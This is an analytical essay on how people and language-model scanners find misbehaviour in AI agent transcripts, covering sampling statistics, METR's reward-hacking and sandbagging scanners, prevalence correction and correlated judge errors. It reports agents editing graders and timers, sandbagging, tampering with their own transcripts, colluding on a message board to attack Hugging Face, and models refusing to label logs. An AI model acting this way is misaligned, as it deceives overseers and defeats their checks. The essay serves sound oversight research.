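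Some teams read every transcript. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), people read all 900 without predefined categories, noting patterns such as a model confusing columns with similar names. When they first saw a pattern in a later model, they checked the earlier models' transcripts for it. If each transcript were 20,000 tokens long, reading all 900 once would take about 900 hours. That is possible for a research project, but not for every new model on every benchmark.

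### An experiment that could settle it

None of this evidence directly compares how well people and models notice things nobody told them to look for. Several studies have parts of the design needed for that comparison. For example, *SleuthBench* (2026) tests models as data analysts by hiding faults and patterns in tables.

| Study | What the researchers hid | What the readers knew | Who read |
|---|---|---|---|
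| Yanai and Lercher | A gorilla in a dataset | Nothing about the gorilla | Students |
| Posit | Realistic faults in plots | Nothing about the faults | Models |
| *SleuthBench* | Faults and patterns in tables | The kind of question to answer | Models |
| Stein and colleagues | Cheating and sabotage among innocent transcripts | The property to look for | Models |

In a decisive experiment, researchers would plant anomalies in real evaluation logs without telling the people or models reading them what the anomalies were or that any had been planted. Both would be asked to report anything an evaluator should know, and both would get the same background on the benchmark and scaffold. They would also need equal budgets in money, because an hour of a person's wages would pay for a model to scan a lot of logs.

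The plants should vary in how obvious they are and how often they occur. Some should be visible in one message, like the chestnuts. Others should require outside knowledge to recognize, like o3's claims about running code, or appear only when someone compares several runs. People who had no part in building the scanners should choose the plants, since a scanner's designers would tend to plant what it can find.

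A model that reads every transcript has a large advantage over someone who reads a sample when an anomaly appears only once. If the anomaly appears in 50 of 1,000 transcripts, an attentive person who reads 100 will see it about five times and almost certainly notice it. The model would probably notice it too, unless its prompt or summaries systematically leave out that kind of thing, in which case reading more examples wouldn't help.

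The researchers should then ask each reader directly about the anomalies they missed, as Shin's comparison of prompts suggests. The answers would show whether the reader had been looking for the wrong things or lacked the knowledge to recognise the problem. The researchers should also count false alarms, because a model that calls every transcript unusual would find every planted anomaly. Real logs also contain anomalies that nobody planted, so judges who don't know which reader wrote a report would have to assess the unplanted findings too.

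## How much each method misses

No one has yet run such a contest, but when evaluators know which behaviour they are looking for, they can calculate or measure how much each method misses. The calculations below assume a collection of 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 (1%) contain the behaviour. Real rates can be close to this. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a Transluce study of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%.

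### How many transcripts a person has to read

Someone who opens one transcript at random has a 99% chance of opening an innocent one. If they open *n*, the chance that all of them are innocent is 0.99ⁿ. For any prevalence *p*, the chance of meeting at least one true case is therefore

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of transcripts, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one case (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If it occurs in 0.1%, the chance drops to about 10%.

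| Transcripts read | Chance of at least one case if 1% are true | Chance if 0.1% are true | Average number of cases met if 1% are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1 of 100 |
| 298 | 95% | 26% | 3 of 100 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10 of 100 |

(The formula treats the collection as much larger than the sample, so it is slightly pessimistic in the last row.)

A person who reads 298 transcripts will probably learn that the behaviour exists, but will see only about three of the 100 cases. That may be enough to repair a benchmark, because one copied answer can show where the task leaks the answer, but not to correct the scores or find out whether any of the other 97 runs did damage outside the test.

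The sample also has to be random across transcripts. Suppose the 10,000 transcripts are ten runs on each of 1,000 tasks, and all 100 cases come from ten leaky tasks. A reader who picks ten tasks at random and reads every run on them still reads 100 transcripts, but their chance of finding a case is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10% instead of 63%. Reading every run on a task is therefore better for understanding that task than for searching a collection. CAISI's finding that several models got around the same few CVE-Bench tasks suggests that such clustering is common enough to worry about.

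If the reader finds nothing, the same formula gives the highest prevalence still compatible with a clean sample. Evaluators who accept a 5% risk of error set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. For small *p* the answer is about 2.996 ÷ *n*, which statisticians round to 3/*n* and call the rule of three. If 100 transcripts contain no cases, the prevalence could still be as high as about 3%, or 300 cases in the collection. To claim that the behaviour occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000, someone would have to read about 3,000 transcripts and find nothing.

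### Why readers miss cases they have opened

All of this assumes that readers recognise every case they open, but research on visual search suggests they will miss some. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a search task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

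Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital's breast cancer screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday work than in that session, where half of the cases had cancer. The images were the same, so the difficulty of the cancers can't explain the difference.

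When targets are rare, people seem to demand more evidence before they report one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the usual pattern, in which searchers have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, decide more quickly that nothing is there, and look at fewer objects. Attention also matters. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence and, as the title indicates, attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

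Most of the obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but this also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also calls the effect stubborn, and lists airport screeners and drivers among those who show it.

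Targets are about as rare in those jobs as in many logs. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts prevalence well below 1% for cancer screening and baggage checks, and CAISI confirmed cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs. But searching an image takes seconds, while reading a transcript can take 40 minutes and requires following an argument. Even with images, the effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. The 30% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the miss rate for log readers.

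There is some direct evidence that readers of transcripts miss a lot. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Two annotators separately labelled 80 test conversations using the same codebook. They agreed on 72 (90%), and seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. The first annotator found defects in 15 conversations and the second in nine, with eight in common. Of the 15 real defects they found between them, the second annotator had missed at least six, even though the defects weren't rare and the conversations had only five to nine customer turns.

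If log readers missed 30% of cases, a person who read all 10,000 transcripts in the example would find 70 of the 100 cases. Reading them at 40 minutes each would take more than 6,600 hours. Finding no cases in a sample of 100 transcripts would also be weaker evidence that cases are rare, because the upper limit on prevalence would be 4.3% instead of 3%.

### How METR measured its scanners

Scanners can cover the whole collection, so their misses come from failing to recognise what they read. Measuring those misses takes a large validation set, and METR released its MALT dataset in October 2025 to provide one. Its 10,919 transcripts cover 403 tasks and 21 models, and the labels came from several sources:

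| Kind of transcript | Number | How METR obtained the label |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking that nobody asked for | 103 | Searches for odd scores and keywords, with some help from language models, then a check by hand |
| Sandbagging and related behaviour on instruction | 1,505 | METR told a model to behave this way |
| Innocent, checked | 1,014 | People reviewed the run |
| Presumed innocent | 8,229 | Nobody reviewed the run or detected anything in it |

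The remaining runs show other unprompted behaviour, such as giving up early, and a run can have more than one label. METR expects about 6% of the labels in the last row to be wrong. That would be roughly 490 transcripts, several times the number of natural reward hacks it had found. Many of the errors may involve milder behaviour, though. METR tested its scanners only on the runs that people had reviewed.

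METR looked for natural sandbagging but found no severe examples, so it had to create them. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways without revealing this in its code or answers. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made detection trivial, so METR had a second model remove those mentions.

The scanners were language models with a simple prompt. Each received a transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated in every piece for context, and gave a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. An evaluator turns these scores into flags by choosing a threshold. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms, so the recall and false positive rate at a single threshold don't fully describe a scanner.

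AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen transcript with the target behaviour gets a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript without it, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. METR's best scanners reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

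An AUROC of 0.96 can look better than it is when the behaviour is rare. It means that, on average, a true case outranks 96% of innocent transcripts. The running example has 9,900 innocent transcripts, so on average about 396 of them would score higher than a true case, and someone reading down the list from the top would have to get through many of them.

METR also reported recall at a false positive rate of 5%, which it estimated was about the most its staff could handle during an evaluation. At that rate, the best scanners caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

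These figures could be too low or too high. METR used one prompt for all the models and didn't refine it, so a better prompt would probably catch more. But the natural cases were only those METR had found, partly through keywords and odd scores. A hack that left an ordinary score and used none of the keywords was less likely to enter the dataset, and may also be harder for a scanner to notice. The instructed sandbagging was often obvious. METR also made the main test easier by leaving out runs with other kinds of bad behaviour, so the scanners only had to separate the target behaviour from innocent runs. The sample was also small. If all 103 cases were in the test, the margin of error on 87% is about six or seven points either way.

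### What the scanners overlooked

Some of the missed cases were blatant. In one run, an agent had to speed up some graphics-processor code. It replaced the clock that the scoring program used, so that only a thousandth of the real time appeared to have passed, and described the trick in a comment in its code. The scanner, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored the run 0 and wrote that the agent had improved the code "without manipulating the scoring script, mocking timers, or exploiting the environment". An evaluator who read this explanation but not the transcript would have been more confident in the wrong answer than one who had seen only the score.

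Outside the dataset, METR's scanners also failed to flag a few obvious cases of reward hacking during its evaluation of GPT-5. METR knows about these misses only because its staff later found the cases by other methods.

The scores were also poorly calibrated. Scanners rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, though GPT-5 did so more than the others. An evaluator could normally reduce false alarms by raising the threshold and accepting lower recall, but if most flagged transcripts already have a score of 10, there is no higher threshold to choose.

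Access to the agent's reasoning made little difference in detecting reward hacking, which usually appears in the code. It mattered more for sandbagging, since a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. METR thinks some sandbagging leaves no evidence in the transcript.

### Newer models on the same transcripts

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's tests in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack prompted their work. The agents in that hack had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on model calls to analyse the evidence, and warned that its analysis agents might have made errors nobody had caught. It had no labelled transcripts from the incident to use in estimating the number of errors.

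Hall and Thompson used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano again and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best scanners caught nearly all of the reward hacking, well above METR's 87%, and around 80% of the sandbagging, close to METR's 78%.

Every scanner caught one case that resembles the clock trick. OpenAI's o3 was supposed to build a system for solving programming problems, and noticed that it shared a software library with the grader. It edited the scoring function so that every answer would pass, and wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would believe every submission was correct. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, says that the scanners missed subtle cases of reward hacking, and puts the detection rate for sandbagging at between 71% and 81%.

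According to the same report, GPT-5 caught about 98% of the reward hacking. GPT-5 was also METR's best scanner, so newer models can't fully explain the improvement. METR has published only 7,179 of the transcripts, so the rerun may have used a different selection of cases, and small changes in the set-up could also have mattered. The same model with nearly the same prompt missed about 13% of cases in one test and 2% in another. Recall evidently depends on the transcripts and the set-up as well as the model, so it is risky to quote a single figure for GPT-5's recall.

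Two of the strongest models in the rerun, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, produced no results because they refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the studies would be comparable. In routine use, a refusal leaves the transcript unchecked. If the software records the absence of a flag as "innocent", every refusal on a true case becomes a miss, so it would be sensible to count refusals separately.

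### From error rates to a pile of flags

Applied to the running example, METR's figures for reward hacking give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Innocent transcripts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 582 | 9,418 | 10,000 |

The scanner catches 87 of the 100 cases and misses 13. It also raises 495 false alarms, because it wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 logs that don't contain a case. Precision is 87 ÷ 582, or about 15%, so roughly six flags in seven are wrong.

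The flags still help a human reader a lot. The 582 flagged transcripts would include 87 true cases, compared with about six expected in 582 transcripts chosen at random. But at 40 minutes each, the flagged transcripts would take 388 hours to read in full. The citations that some scanners provide would cut this time considerably.

Raising the scanner's recall so that it caught 98 cases instead of 87 would increase precision only from 15% to about 17%. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.9% without loss of recall. METR says that its scanners need significant improvement for uses that can tolerate very few false alarms.

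Prevalence has an even larger effect, though the scanner is the same in every row of this table:

| Prevalence | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 130 | 450 | 66% |
| 1% | 87 | 13 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | about 9 | about 1 | about 500 | 2% |

The ratio of false alarms to catches depends on prevalence, the share of transcripts that are true cases, so it means little without that figure. OpenTools gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. A scanner with a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 5% would produce that ratio if about 3.3% of the transcripts were true cases. If only 2% were, the false positive rate would have to be 3% at the same recall.

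The 13 missed cases are hard to find afterwards because they are scattered among 9,418 unflagged transcripts, a prevalence of 0.14%. A reader would have to read roughly 2,000 of those transcripts for a 95% chance of finding even one. This is why evaluators usually know much more about their scanners' false alarms than about their misses.

### Misses that follow a pattern

When a person reads a random sample of transcripts, the ones they don't open are, on average, like the ones they do, so the sample still supports conclusions about the rest. But the scanner's 13 misses may all have something in common, and a second run would probably miss most of them again.

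The coffee-ordering agent is an example of a patterned failure. A language model judged each conversation, and a separate pass-or-fail check decided whether to report it as a failure. In one batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, but the check reported no failures. Using the rule of three, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the check's recall is at most about 13%. In another batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems.

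The logs suggest that the defects were missed because of the check's design, not because the language model couldn't detect them. The check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and did not use the judge's ratings. The judge could mark a conversation down for only three things: misunderstanding the customer's intent, using the wrong brand voice, or poor personalisation. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes led to a failure. Of the notes, 114 described problems with confirming an order or with the cart's contents, and the judge filed 113 of those under brand voice.

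So the "one in five" figure reflects the system's poor connections more than the model's reading. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the 125 notes were correct, so the judge's own recall is unknown. Even so, an evaluator who finds that a scanner has missed something should check its written explanations before replacing the model, because they may contain the observation even if the scanner had no way to report it.

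Zhang and colleagues also think some of the failures come from how the judge reads. The judge did best on faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, and worst on faults that depend on several turns. In one test, a customer discovers a dairy allergy halfway through the conversation and asks to confirm the order anyway. To see the danger, the judge has to compare that message with the drinks already in the cart. METR's scanner, which read long transcripts in pieces, may have had the same difficulty with hacks whose parts were far apart in the transcript.

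Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three saboteur models, and the automated auditor alone exposed only one. Its overall measures and written report did not identify the other two. A person found the evidence needed to catch them by reading some of the transcripts with the highest automated scores for concerning behaviour.

### Correcting the count

Hall and Thompson conclude that their scanners aren't suitable where catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, because an estimate can be corrected if the scanner's error rates are known. In the running example, the scanner flags 5.82% of the transcripts, almost six times the true share, and simple algebra recovers the true share from that figure.

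Let *a* be the share of transcripts flagged, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. The flags consist of the true cases that the scanner caught and the innocent transcripts that it flagged by mistake:

*a* = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for the prevalence gives

*p* = (*a* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

With the example's numbers, the formula gives (0.0582 − 0.05) ÷ (0.87 − 0.05) = 0.0082 ÷ 0.82 = 0.01, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language models that grade other models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

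The correction works perfectly here because the example uses exactly the right error rates. In practice, an evaluator takes them from a validation set, and the new transcripts may be different. Suppose the evaluator assumes METR's 5% false positive rate, but the true rate on the new logs is slightly higher or lower:

| True false positive rate | Share flagged | Estimated prevalence (truth: 1%) |
|---|---|---|
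| 4% | 4.83% | −0.2% |
| 5% | 5.82% | 1.0% |
| 6% | 6.81% | 2.2% |

An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. When a behaviour is rare, nearly all the flags are false alarms, so subtracting the expected false alarms from the total leaves a small remainder that is sensitive to errors in either number. Errors in recall change the estimate less. If the true recall were 60% instead of 87%, the estimate would be about 0.7%.

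Chance alone can produce an error of this size. A false positive rate of 5% measured on METR's 1,014 checked innocent runs has a margin of about 1.3 points either way. If 20% of the transcripts were true cases, that margin would shift the estimate by only about 1.3 points, which most evaluators could accept. But to estimate a prevalence of 1% to within half a point, an evaluator would need more than 10,000 labelled innocent transcripts, more than the example collection contains. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore seems right for common behaviours and too optimistic for rare ones.

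Researchers have run into these limits when using the correction on other tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The model's false positive rate was 3.2%, based on 94 labelled pairs, and the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the model judged a smaller share of pairs to be similar. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a worse case. For one dataset, an error rate was based on only three labels and three of the four corrected figures were below zero, so the researchers kept the uncorrected rates as their main result.

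The formula also doesn't work when a scanner flags nothing. For the coffee-ordering agent's check, *a* is zero, so the estimate is zero or less, even though people had confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues point out that no multiplier can turn a count of zero into the true number. If the check had flagged 10% of conversations with a recall of about 20%, the true share of conversations with defects could have been from about 30% to 55%, depending on the check's false positive rate, which they hadn't measured.

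Borrowed error rates cause the most trouble when evaluators compare two models. Evaluators can halve the labelling by measuring the scanner's error rates on one model's outputs and using the same rates for the second model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tried this with two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answering biology questions. The judge was marking answers as correct or incorrect instead of scanning logs, but the correction formula is the same. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The raw marks from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction made the error much larger, and the whole interval put the wrong model ahead.

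The judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones than Qwen's. Youden's *J* (*r* − *f*), which measures this ability, was about 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by *J*, so a small *J* magnifies any mismatch. When Fiedler used separate error rates for each model, the confident mistake disappeared, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to be useful. Other methods, which rely more directly on a labelled sample of each model's outputs, got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead.

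The main problem with using METR's scanner to correct prevalence estimates is that both of its error rates come from one collection of software and research tasks. Dividing by its *J* of 0.82 is a smaller problem. On CVE-Bench, Mohl and colleagues' scanners flagged almost every run for accessing the answer. If a scanner flagged 95% of the runs there, correcting with METR's rates would give a prevalence of 110%. An evaluator would see that this is impossible, but could miss the error if the borrowed rates were only slightly wrong, because the result would look plausible.

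When a behaviour is rare, having people check every flag before estimating anything is safer. In the running example, they would reject the 495 false alarms and confirm 87 cases. Dividing 87 by the recall of 0.87 gives 100, so the estimate no longer depends on the false positive rate. A borrowed recall figure can still mislead. If the scanner had caught only 60 cases, the evaluator would estimate 69 instead of 100. But the error in the estimate is proportional to the error in the recall, and the estimate can't be negative.

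This method assumes that the people checking the flags judge them correctly. True cases make up 15% of flagged transcripts, against 1% of the whole collection, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect, but a checker who expects false alarms may still dismiss a real case. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes almost exactly this mistake. The model cheated so rarely on a new benchmark that peralice, after skimming the flagged runs and the model's accounts of them, took the flags for bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the flags were right. The model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

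## Whose judgement can be trusted

peralice already had the right transcripts open but misread them, and nearly dismissed the flags on Fable 5.2. Recall and false positive rates measure whether a scanner marks the right transcripts, but an evaluator also needs to know what happened in them, how serious it was and why the agent did it. People and language models can both get this wrong. The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives an unusually frank account of how models get it wrong.

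### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

The attack began during tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. While looking for other ways to pass, some of them found that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used.

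Three outside investigators then spent six days over three visits at OpenAI's offices, trying to work out what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

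They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to about 10,000 novels. At six hours a novel, one person would need about 30 working years to read them. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days would have finished about 30 novels, or 0.3% of the total.

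The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model calls cost $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI covered with free credits. Sol went through the whole collection twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. It explained why it picked each passage and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other analysis agents then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote up their conclusions. In much of the work, the same model therefore chose, rated and summarised the evidence, though the investigators read many of the write-ups and checked selected passages themselves.

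They also had to find out what was missing from the collection. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. An analysis agent searched this set for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack and found three. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, using a simple search for agents that had used the message board. An analysis agent then traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact step at which an agent had written them. METR estimates that the final collection covers a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, because many transcripts lack small pieces. The agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

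### What the analysis agents got wrong

Some of the errors were factual. One analysis agent left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent with an open-ended instruction to look for interesting events made many claims that closer checking did not support, although it also found real conflicts between the attacking agents. An early scan for deception missed the altered transcripts. A later scan designed to find them identified 96 but missed several, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

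Misjudgements were harder to catch than factual errors. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to a private Hugging Face project, and had described the change in harmless-sounding terms. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", meaning the message board on which the attackers were coordinating.

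A second opinion from the same model therefore made the reading worse. This may be because the transcripts consist largely of an agent explaining why its next step makes sense, and a reader who follows the explanation closely can end up accepting its premises.

An evaluator can't correct for this by assuming that everything is somewhat worse than the analysis suggests. METR worries that Sol was too charitable about deception, but also that it exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The charitable reading may also sometimes be right. When one attacking agent considered a method because it would look "less suspicious", an analysis agent argued that this meant less suspicious to an automated filter, not to a person. METR lists the case among possible attempts to evade people and records the objection without deciding whether it is correct.

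People could have corrected more of these errors if the analysis had been easier to check. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which would take more than 33 hours to read at two minutes a page, without checking any transcripts. The write-ups were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings, and the quoted passages made little sense without a lot of context. For three of the twelve scans, the investigators had no time to read or use much of the final analysis.

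Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, missing key details or very hard to understand. These agents were about as capable as the ones they were studying, but each could read only a tiny fraction of the material at once, and they may have had trouble getting useful work out of their sub-agents.

The most serious limitation is that Sol might have misreported on purpose. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol, and the rest were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have detected them. It also suggests that reading so many transcripts of agents helping each other could have encouraged Sol to cover for them. Greenblatt says the investigators had no strong reason to expect sabotage, which is reasonable because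 every known error looks like carelessness or poor judgement. But nearly all the analysis came from one family of models, so the investigators had little independent evidence to check for sabotage.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. This is easy to accept for the message board mistake but less obvious for the missing data and the overlooked alterations, because tired people make such mistakes too and nobody could have spent 30 years checking.

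### What the investigation still established

The investigators learned things that three people reading by hand could not have discovered in the time available. Albergotti therefore goes too far in taking the investigation as evidence against the idea that people can use AI to keep other AI in check.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. A single transcript would have shown one agent's excitement at finding others, but not how many there were. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. By tracing messages from writer to reader, the investigators also identified an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work that originated with that agent, sometimes through intermediaries.

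The analysis also suggested that the agents attacked mainly to reach the grader or learn about it, whereas the usual explanation was that they wanted the benchmark's answers. The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got them. Analysis agents labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They labelled 97 as wanting access to the grader or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other runs. When the analysis agents had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the grader for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to inspect these labels carefully, so they deserve less confidence than the counts of messages.

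A scan for agents that thought about warning a human found between three and six, and none of them gave a warning. A small random sample couldn't have shown that such thoughts were this rare. The scans missed things elsewhere, so a few more agents may have considered it, but the count would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred to change the overall conclusion.

The findings are most reliable where the investigators could test them against known facts. The transcripts had no times for individual steps, so analysis agents estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. The investigators hid about 139,000 of the known times and compared them with the estimates. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. No similar test exists for judging whether an agent meant to deceive someone.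 Investigating an attack requires a lot of strategic judgement and understanding of adversaries. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) found that agents at AI companies did much worse on tasks that required either, although they could complete large projects when progress was easy to verify.

Sloan (2026), in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph*, points out that people who read documents themselves find new questions as well as answers. The investigation partly supports this. The investigators added the scan for altered transcripts only after following up on an earlier scan and finding examples it had missed. Models had helped find the material, but someone still had to realise that it raised a new question.

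### Models that make the same mistakes

An obvious response to Sol's errors would be to have other models check its work. This helps only if they make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often they do. Their starting point was a formula that compares the agreement between two models with the agreement expected by chance:

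similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82%. If they match on 91% instead, that is 9 percentage points above the expected 82%, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

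Researchers had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to thousands of difficult exam questions. The judges had no answer key, but the researchers knew each model's accuracy from a multiple-choice version of the same questions. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

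Earlier studies found that models favour their own writing, so some leaderboards leave the judge model out of the ranking. Goel and colleagues show that excluding the judge isn't enough, because the preference extends to similar models. "Preference" may be the wrong word, since a judge that holds the same false belief as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right without favouring anyone. An answer key would remove much of that problem, which may partly explain why CAISI's reviewers improved when they received the intended solutions.

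Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. If that trend has continued since early 2025, better scanners will miss fewer things overall, but when one misses something, the others will be more likely to miss it too. The study can't show that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

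Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what this means for a panel. Nine models from seven developers had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority of 100 human labels counted as the right answer. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to convert *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

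Here *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. For the nine judges, *φ* was 0.39, so they were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. With the same correlation, CAISI's panel of three reviewers would be equivalent to about 1.7.

When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, and the most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

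Many of these short texts were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be defensible minority readings. The correlation could be lower for agent transcripts, where facts such as whether a file changed are less open to interpretation. But the judges were worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. The results don't show why. The judges might share assumptions from training or read the rubric too literally, or the rubric might depend on unwritten conventions. In the last case, a person new to the rubric would probably make the same mistakes.

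METR's evidence can't confirm that Sol's charitable readings came from its similarity to the agents it was studying. The agents' reasoning was persuasive and might have had the same effect on an unrelated model. Testing this would require giving several models the same passages, with and without the agents' reasoning, and comparing their verdicts with those of people.

### How well people agree

Researchers usually judge a scanner against human labels, so it matters how often two people would give a transcript the same label. They normally report this agreement as Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as the similarity formula above. Kappa is 1 when two people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

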